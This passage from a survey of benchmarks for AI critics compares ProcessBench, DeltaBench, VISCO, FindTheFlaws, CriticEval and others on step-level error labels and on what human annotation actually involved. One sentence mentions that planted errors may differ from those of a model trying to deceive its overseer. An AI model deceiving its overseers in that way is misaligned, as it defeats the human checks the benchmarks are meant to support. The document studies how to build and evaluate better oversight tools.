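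| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 58.4% | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.1% | 69.9% | 46.7 |

The two Llama models have the same F1, but the older one raised false alarms on 30% of the correct solutions and the newer one on 6%. The first column doesn't distinguish a critic that accepts a wrong solution from one that rejects it but blames the wrong step, since neither gets credit.

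The step labels also reveal errors in solutions that a benchmark would label "correct" if it compared only final answers. Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to the school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH, the other olympiad-level part. Some of these errors may be minor, because the annotators' instructions also count a missing justification as an error.

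### Every section or sentence

Models tested on DeltaBench must find all the errors, not just the first. Its reasoning comes from three models, including DeepSeek-R1, and covers mathematics, programming, science and general puzzles. An average item has about 4,400 tokens and 16 sections, each dealing with one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. For a wrong section, annotators also record the step where the error begins, an explanation and a correction.

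He et al. calculate an F1 score for how well a critic finds the sections with errors in each item, then average the scores across items. In early 2025 the best critic, GPT-4-turbo, scored only 40.8. On average, it found 57% of the sections with errors, and 37% of the sections it flagged actually had errors. It located the first error in 57% of the items and at least one error in 69%.

o1-mini was the best critic on ProcessBench, with an average of 87.9, but it scored 19.9 on DeltaBench, about half as much as the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. One likely reason is length, since critics generally did worse on longer reasoning. Another may be how the models approached the task. When He and colleagues analyzed weak results, they found that o1-preview, a related model, often assumed the reasoning was correct without checking it thoroughly, and that some other reasoning models answered the original question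 instead of critiquing the response. A model can therefore score low on DeltaBench either because it can't find errors or because it doesn't attempt the task properly.

Before annotation, programs and language models selected reasoning that was probably wrong, so a critic that assumes everything is correct will fail on almost every item. The benchmark contains many correct sections, but it provides little evidence of how often a critic would reject reasoning that is correct throughout.

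Of VISCO's 1,645 answers, 502 reach the wrong conclusion, 179 reach the right one through at least one wrong sentence, and 964 contain no error. Every sentence is labeled right or wrong, and each wrong one has explanations from three annotators. The critic judges the final answer and each sentence, and explains the errors it finds.

These tasks produce three F1 scores, and the overall score, VISCore, is their geometric mean:

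VISCore = (F1 for answers × F1 for sentences × F1 for explanations)^(1/3)

An explanation counts only if the critic flags a wrong sentence and identifies its main error. GPT-4o judges this by comparing the explanation with the human ones, and it agreed with the researchers on 80 of 100 explanations. The small model LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored 44.6 for answers and 33.6 for sentences, but only 6.9 for explanations. Its VISCore is 21.8, below the ordinary average of 28.4, because the formula penalizes a critic that guesses labels but cannot justify them.

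GPT-4o, the best critic in the 2024 tests, scored 63.0, 57.2 and 39.8, which gives a VISCore of 52.4. A trained annotator reached 86.5 on a sample of 265 answers, but had the correct final answers, which the critics did not. All the models flagged too few errors, and they did worse on tasks that depend mainly on seeing what is in the image than on tasks that require more reasoning. Wu and colleagues then had critics turn each sentence into questions and check them against the image. This raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points and the score of a weaker model, InternVL2-26B, by 13.5. VISCO also tests correction, where human critiques helped far more than the models' own.

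### Rejecting a solution without finding its flaw

FindTheFlaws compares the two abilities directly. One of its datasets, GPQA Diamond Plus, has 191 difficult science questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution. The critic gives a verdict and describes the first error, and a Claude model checks whether the description matches the expert's. The F1 for verdicts uses correct solutions as the positive class, while VISCO's uses errors, so the two scores can't be compared.

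| Critic | F1 for verdicts | Flawed solutions rejected | First error identified | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 92.1% | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| o3-mini | 0.70 | 95.8% | 61.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 74.9% | 41.0% | 65.9% |

The three critics have almost equal scores on verdicts, but GPT-4o identified far fewer of the errors. o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution, but it also rejected 44.5% of the correct ones (last column), so some of its right verdicts probably came from a general tendency to reject.

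The contrast is even clearer on medical exam questions that Recchia and colleagues chose because GPT-4 usually answered them wrongly. Llama 3.3 70B accepted every correct answer and 76% of the flawed ones, and identified only 5% of the flaws. o3-mini identified 66%, while a single clinician matched a colleague's description in only 34% of cases. The clinician's low score may partly reflect disagreement about which fault matters most. On the constructed language Lojban, an expert identified 87% of the flaws and every model did clearly worse.

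Critics also struggled to spot flawed arguments that reached the right conclusion. In one programming task, the arguments correctly classified programs as working or faulty but gave wrong reasons. The best model, o3-mini, identified the problem in 23.6% of cases, and human programmers in 26.4%.

### Natural and planted errors

ProcessBench, DeltaBench and VISCO use natural errors, which models made while trying to answer the question. FindTheFlaws has both natural and planted errors. Its medical answers contain GPT-4's own mistakes, while for a mathematics dataset GPT-4 planted an error in each correct solution it was given. The errors in its law, surgery and Lojban arguments are between the two kinds, because models had to argue for each of two possible answers, one of which was wrong.

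A critic that finds natural errors has shown that it can catch mistakes models really make, although the mix of mistakes changes as models improve. A planted error may be of a kind that models rarely make, or it may stand out because the surrounding text was written for a correct solution. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may also differ from those of a model trying to deceive its overseer.

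The location of a planted error can be debatable, although planting it should make the label more certain because somebody knows what changed. Recchia and colleagues could confirm each bug planted in their programs by running tests. When they gave a language model both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and asked for the first error, its answer matched the stored label on 92.6% of the mathematics solutions but only 73.8% of the science ones. Some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes, but a critic that doesn't see the correct version could hardly be expected to do better.

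The main advantage of planting errors is control over difficulty. Experts rewrote or modified most of the flawed science solutions to deceive a non-expert with internet access. For the faulty programs, Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that GPT-4 had missed. Researchers can control the difficulty of natural errors only by selecting which ones to include, as with the medical questions. But selecting errors that one model misses may make the dataset harder for that model and related models than for others.

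Planted errors also allow controlled experiments. Wu and colleagues had a language model insert an error into the middle sentence of correct answers without changing the sentences around it. Critics then flagged many more of the unchanged sentences, especially those after the error, even though they were still correct. With natural errors, it would be harder to tell whether the later sentences were wrong or the critic was exaggerating the effect of an earlier error.

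### Where the labels become uncertain

In the painting example, the arithmetic in steps 5 to 8 is correct, but it uses a wrong area, so every result is false. Annotators might therefore disagree about whether to mark these steps right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for the first error, but a critic then gets no credit for noticing the unrelated mistake about the discount in step 9.

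A solution also has no natural division into steps. Some models start a new paragraph for every line of algebra, while others put several arguments in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks, and in DeltaBench, GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections. These choices affect scores. If steps 3 and 4 of the painting solution formed one section, a critic that placed the error in step 3 instead of step 4 would get full credit.

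VISCO treats each sentence as a step, but a sentence can contain more than one claim. In one example, a sentence states that a toilet is directly behind a cat and that the cat shows no sign of turning away from it. The first claim is right and the second is wrong, so the whole sentence counts as wrong. A critic that objected to the toilet's position would still get credit for labeling the sentence as wrong, and only the test of explanations would reveal its mistake.

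Most of these benchmarks leave out at least some of the items that annotators disagreed about. For ProcessBench, three annotators examined each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three did. Even among the wrong Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for correct solutions to the school problems. The discarded items therefore probably include many of the hardest ones.

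Zheng and colleagues also removed the solutions, fewer than 1%, that had a wrong final answer but no error that the annotators could find. Unless the stored answer was wrong, each of these solutions must contain an error that several experts missed, even with a correct solution for comparison. They would be valuable tests for a strong critic, but they have no reliable labels.

In the law, surgery and Lojban arguments of FindTheFlaws, 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%) have no agreed label and don't count towards the scores. VISCO's annotators instead discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Discussion keeps difficult items in the benchmark, but a confident annotator may persuade the others of a wrong label. Dropping disputed items makes the remaining labels more reliable, so the better choice depends on whether a benchmark needs reliable labels or a representative sample of errors.

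### Step labels from models

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes, mainly to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. One common method has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and labels the step correct if the continuations often reach the right answer.

Three reward models trained in roughly this way averaged between 26.6 and 31.5 on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues trained their own on PRM800K, a public dataset of human step labels, and it averaged 56.5. The labels may not account for the whole gap, because the models also differ in what they were built from. But the method has a weakness on hard problems, where models often reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and the method can then label that step as right.

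A reward model's result also depends on the cut-off score below which a step counts as wrong. On DeltaBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2 with one cut-off, well below GPT-4-turbo, and 46.5 with another, above GPT-4-turbo. He et al. chose the first cut-off because they believe the second overstates the model's ability.

ProcessBench remains in use. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, report results on it for a small reward model with 4 billion parameters. They argue that labels for the first error are incomplete, because newer models often notice and repair their own mistakes. Their model therefore estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and r, that it repairs an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the new probability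 is

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

Suppose p is 0.95 before step 4 of the painting solution, and the model gives that step a b of 0.8 and an r of 0.1. Then p falls to about 0.20. If the next step corrected the area, with a b of 0.05 and an r of 0.9, p would rise to 0.91.

Gan and colleagues combined human step labels with cheaper labels that record only whether the final answer is right. The resulting model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 for step labels alone and 56.2 for answer labels alone. Answer labels can therefore supplement human step labels but not replace them. Removing the possibility that a later step repairs an error lowered the score by only 1.3 points, but ProcessBench is a weak test of this idea because it asks for the first error and gives no credit for recognizing a later repair.

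PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so Gan and colleagues needed another source of labels to examine repairs in later steps. They had another language model, Qwen3-32B, judge those steps and collected about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring ones. The reward model generally gave higher repair scores to the steps that Qwen3-32B labelled as repairs. This shows that the two models tend to agree, but both could mistake a confident restatement for a repair, and that agreement would still count in the reward model's favour.

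## What "human annotated" means

Researchers tend to trust a benchmark more if people helped produce its labels and reference critiques, but it often isn't clear what those people did. Lan and colleagues compare CriticEval with other benchmarks in two tables that are inconsistent about human annotation. The first lists Auto-J's test set and Luo and colleagues' CriticBench as having none, while the second lists both as human annotated. MT-Bench is listed as human annotated only in the first, but the tables cite different papers for it and may describe different versions of the data.

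Auto-J and CriticBench can each defensibly be labelled human annotated or not. The first table gives a size only for Auto-J's written feedback, while the second also includes its comparisons, in which people chose the better response. This may explain the second table's answer. Luo and colleagues describe CriticBench's method as "requiring no extra human intervention", but people had already written the solutions and tests that the labelling programs use.

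"Human annotation" can refer to at least five jobs:

| Job | Example |
|---|---|
| Labelling responses | CriticEval's annotators adjusted the scores that GPT-4 gave to responses |
| Settling disputes over labels | Reviewers for Lin and colleagues decided when a program and GPT-4 disagreed |
| Revising a model's critiques | CriticEval's annotators edited GPT-4's drafts |
| Writing critiques | Paid writers produced 1,317 critiques to train Shepherd |
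| Rating critiques | People scored the output of Shepherd and its competitors |

These jobs support different claims. If people label the responses, researchers can check whether a critic's scores agree with human ones, but not whether its reasons are sound. If people rate critiques, researchers can check the judge model, but this doesn't correct any errors in the reference critiques that the judge reads.

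### Answer keys and expert answers

Luo and colleagues wanted a method that could extend to many tasks, ideally without human work. A program can label a response whenever there is an answer key or a set of tests. For tasks such as translation, they suggest letting a language model assess the responses, though they acknowledge this has limitations.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the answer key. Luo and colleagues note that when models consistently fail a question, the stored answer may be wrong. Their difficulty filter removes many such questions, but it protects less against wrong answers in programming, where they removed only the easier questions.

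Lin and colleagues found a mislabelled response in HumanEval, a programming dataset that both CriticBenches use. The task is to keep only the words in a sentence whose length is a prime number. The response checks only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it wrongly drops an 11-letter word such as "information". The response still passes every test because no test sentence contains a word longer than nine letters. GPT-4 and a human reviewer both rejected it. Luo and colleagues' program would have labelled it correct, so a critic that noticed the mistake would have lost a point.

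Zeng and colleagues also use existing answers for MM-CRITIC, but they prompt GPT-4o to emulate a human expert and do the rest of the annotation.

A known answer helps GPT-4o more with labeling a response right or wrong than with writing the critique. Suppose a question about a chart has the answer 42 and the response is 47. GPT-4o can easily label the response wrong, but it has to work out for itself whether the mistake came from misreading the axis or from bad arithmetic. Open-ended questions are harder still, because a good response can differ from the reference answer. The reference critiques therefore only partly reflect the experts' knowledge, although Zeng and colleagues treat them as representing human level.

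In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added human reviewers to a similar process. They needed critiques to train the MuseCritic model, which critiques and scores songs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these from the audio and experts' average ratings, with instructions to explain the ratings without reassessing them. Two music experts then listened to each song and accepted or rejected the critique, mainly based on its factual accuracy. Gemini rewrote rejected critiques until both experts accepted them, which produced 2,199 critiques.

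Reviewers who can only accept or reject a text can't add points they think are missing. The reasons in Gemini's text may also differ from those behind the ratings. If experts found a song forgettable because of its melody, Gemini's critique could attribute this to the rhythm and still seem accurate to a reviewer.

The pass rate also depends on how many reviewers must agree. Zhuang and colleagues later had three experts review each of 100 critiques written by the finished model. All three accepted 82 of them, two accepted another 14, and only one accepted the last 4. The pass rate is 96% if a majority is enough and 82% if all three must agree.

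### People who settle disputes

Lin and colleagues use people less, with a person deciding only when the answer-matching program and GPT-4 disagree. In one case, the stored answer was "polk" and the response was "Polk County". The program marked the response wrong, but GPT-4 and the reviewer accepted it. The reviewer agreed with GPT-4 in all three disputes printed in the paper, including the yo-yo problem.

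Having people review only the disagreements saves a lot of work. If the program mislabeled 5% of the responses and GPT-4 mislabeled 10%, independently of each other, they would disagree on 14% of the 3,825 items, so people would review about 535. Both would be wrong on only 0.5%, or about 19 items, and those errors would go unnoticed because reviewers would never see them.

Assuming independence is generous, however, because a response may reach the right answer through a subtle mistake that both the program and GPT-4 overlook. If GPT-4 missed half of the program's errors, about 96 wrong labels would remain. Reviewing a random sample of the items on which the program and GPT-4 agree would show how common such errors are.

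The review also found faulty questions. In one, Jane and John married on January 2, 1958, and today is their fifth anniversary. The correct date, January 2, 1963, is not among the options, and the stored answer is a date in 1961. If the label followed the stored answer, a critic that judged correctly would be marked wrong. Lan and colleagues also found wrong solutions in their source datasets and told annotators to exclude the affected questions.

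### People who revise drafts

People have a larger role in CriticEval, where several annotators revise GPT-4's drafts and a supervising annotator then combines their work. Lan and colleagues urged the annotators to check facts online, because GPT-4 sometimes invents facts or misses factual errors.

For mathematics and programming, where GPT-4 had the known solution, annotators also had to remove direct mentions of that solution. This makes a reference less likely to reveal the answer to a model that is correcting the response, but a reference can still give the right number without mentioning where it came from.

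Three to five people annotate each score. For meta-feedback, the label is a score for a critique. Three people assign this score because Lan and colleagues consider GPT-4 unreliable at judging critiques.

The annotators came from a crowdsourcing platform and earned about $5.69 an hour. Lan and colleagues call them experts and trained them in several rounds. They acknowledge that an annotator's professional background can cause bias, and chose a varied group to reduce it. The researchers inspected 5% of the finished work, and if they found too many errors, the annotators had to revise it. A sample of this size gives a rough idea of overall quality but is little help in judging the smaller parts of the benchmark. For example, the test set contains 40 corrected translations, so a 5% sample would include about two of them.

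Lan and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.79 between annotators and call the agreement solid. Because a correlation requires numbers, it can describe only the scores. Two annotators could agree closely on scores and still revise the same draft very differently.

The annotators revised about a quarter of the feedback drafts, a third of the comparisons and half of the corrections. So about three quarters of the "human-annotated" feedback is GPT-4 text that people read and left unchanged.

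### People who write critiques

Wang and colleagues paid people to write critiques from scratch and used the 1,317 they kept to train Shepherd. For the 352 test items, people only rated models' critiques. Both of Lan and colleagues' tables list Shepherd as having no human annotation, which is true only if such ratings don't count as annotation.

The writers saw the question, the correct answer and the response. They looked for six kinds of error:

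- arithmetic mistakes
- faulty logic or missing steps
- contradictions with the question
- false or irrelevant information
- redundancy
- violations of common sense

The guidelines include examples of good and bad critiques. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the response calculates half of 48 as 22. A good critique explains that the first step is wrong and that the total should be 72. The critique "48/2=24" is bad because it corrects the error without explaining it. For a response that skips part of an argument, "Missing steps" is bad because it doesn't indicate where the gap is.

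Seeing the correct answer makes errors easier to find, but it also narrows the task. The writers were told to check for false information by relying on the stored answer instead of looking things up, so they could easily miss a false statement that the stored answer doesn't cover. CriticEval's annotators could search the internet, which gave them a better chance of catching it.

Wang and colleagues also edited the results. They removed items whose "correct" answer was faulty. They dropped comments on redundancy and on contradictions with the question because they found these comments unhelpful, and joined the remaining comments into paragraphs with words such as "Firstly".

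Each critique had a single writer, who worked for a specialist company that charged $8 per item. Wang and colleagues call these writers experts, but the stated requirements were native English, strong writing skills and at least a high-school diploma, so their expertise was in writing and not necessarily in the subject of the question.

Most of Shepherd's training data came from Stack Exchange and Reddit users who had replied to somebody's answer, not from annotators. Wang and colleagues searched for replies with phrases such as "incorrect" or "beg to differ", and for replies after which the author had edited the answer. They kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if it had more votes than the answer. This is a cheap source of varied criticism, but the tone can be rough (one critique of an answer about Internet Explorer ends with "Someone pls kill IE"), and votes measure approval rather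 than accuracy.

### Experts who explain a choice

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is the source of HelpSteer3, the dataset in which experts compare two responses and explain their preference. Wang and colleagues, who built MetaJudge on it, argue that asking for reasons also improves the preferences, because annotators who have to justify a choice consider the responses more carefully.

People who explain a choice aren't trying to list every fault. An expert may reject an advertisement because it leaves out the product's name, and not mention that it also has a spelling mistake. Such reasons are well suited to testing whether a critic notices what mattered to people, but less suitable as complete references for feedback on a single response. GPT-5 also influenced the final lists, since it merged the experts' comments and split them into points.

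For their creative-writing set, Wang and colleagues had people write the separate points themselves. Three annotators worked on each of 350 samples, and the researchers removed the 41% on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. Some of the disagreements may have come from careless work, but people also have different tastes in writing. The remaining samples are probably the clearer cases, so a critic may match human opinion more easily on them than on creative writing in general.

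### Missed faults and borrowed ones

Lan and colleagues used GPT-4's drafts to improve quality and reduce cost. In a trial, people who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes overlooked obvious or serious problems. Lan and colleagues cite two OpenAI papers as consistent with this, the one by Saunders and colleagues and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4's drafts can contain false claims, but they are more detailed, and people can correct them.

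The drawback is that the first version influences people's judgement, an effect called anchoring. Lan and colleagues concede that anchoring may have made some of their references worse.

Anchoring probably does more harm when a draft leaves something out than when it contains a false claim. A reviewer can check a false claim directly, but to find an omission they have to search the response again, even though the draft already looks complete. Revised references may therefore be more accurate than thorough.

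More annotators also help less when they all start from the same draft. Suppose the draft covers 80% of the faults in a response, and each reviewer notices a fifth of the rest. Suppose also that a person writing alone notices 60% of all the faults. If everyone works independently and the researchers combine the results, the coverage would be:

| People per response | Revising the same draft | Writing from scratch |
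|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 87% | 84% |
| 3 | 90% | 94% |

The percentages are invented, and real people tend to overlook the same difficult faults, so extra writers would probably add less than the example suggests. But it shows how revision could produce better references than one writer would and worse ones than three would. Lan and colleagues' choice is easy to defend for a benchmark with one annotator per item. With three or more, whether the choice is justified depends on how strongly the draft influences the reviewers.

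### What writing from scratch would cost

Lan and colleagues estimate that writing all of CriticEval's critiques from scratch would have taken 1,350 hours and cost over $28,864, more than they could afford. They calculated the cost by multiplying 3,608 items by $8, the cost of each Shepherd critique. That works out to about 22 minutes per critique and $21 an hour.

Their own annotators earned much less, at $5.69 an hour. At that rate, 1,350 hours would cost about $7,700, although a specialist company's price may also cover more skilled writers and quality control.

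The number of items also seems too high. The benchmark's breakdown lists 2,480 items that test written critiques and 1,128 that test meta-feedback, exactly 3,608 in total. Meta-feedback needs human scores but no new written critique. Writing critiques for the other 2,480 items at $8 each would cost $19,840. Hiring three writers per item, which might be needed to catch most faults, would raise this to $59,520.

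Lan and colleagues don't give the cost of revising the drafts, so it is unclear how much they saved. Checking a draft properly also takes time, because the reviewer has to read the question and the response as carefully as a writer would. If revision was much cheaper, some of the saving may have come from less careful reading.

### What a low revision rate shows

Either most of the feedback drafts that annotators left unchanged were good, or the annotators were too ready to accept them. If annotators change only faulty drafts, the revision rate is the share of drafts with a fault multiplied by the share of those that annotators notice. Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate:

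| Drafts with a fault | Faulty drafts that annotators notice | Revision rate | Faulty references that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The higher rate for corrections also has two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have written worse corrections than feedback, as Lan and colleagues suggest, or the faults in corrections may be easier to see. For example, anyone who cooks will notice that a corrected recipe has no oven temperature, but an annotator can't tell that feedback has missed an error without first finding the error.

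Researchers could distinguish the explanations by planting faults in some drafts, for example by deleting one valid objection from each of 100 good drafts and counting how many the annotators restore. A low revision rate would be reassuring if annotators restored 90 of the objections, but if they restored only 30, many of the unchanged drafts might be incomplete.

### What a benchmark should report

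Instead of a single tick for human annotation, benchmark builders could report:

- what people did for the response labels, the reference critiques and the checks on the judge model
- what the annotators saw before they started, such as a draft, a score or the correct answer
- how many people worked on each item, how often they disagreed, and how many items the researchers dropped as a result
- how many labels reached a person at all, if people only settled disputes
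- how often annotators added a missing point to a draft, how often they removed a false one, and how many planted faults they caught
- what the annotators knew about the subject, since "expert" can mean a music specialist for MuseCritic and a good writer for Shepherd

Publishing the drafts alongside the final references would also help, because other researchers could then grade the same critics against both. If the scores and rankings barely changed, the human revisions would have had little effect on the benchmark's results, however many drafts the annotators had edited.
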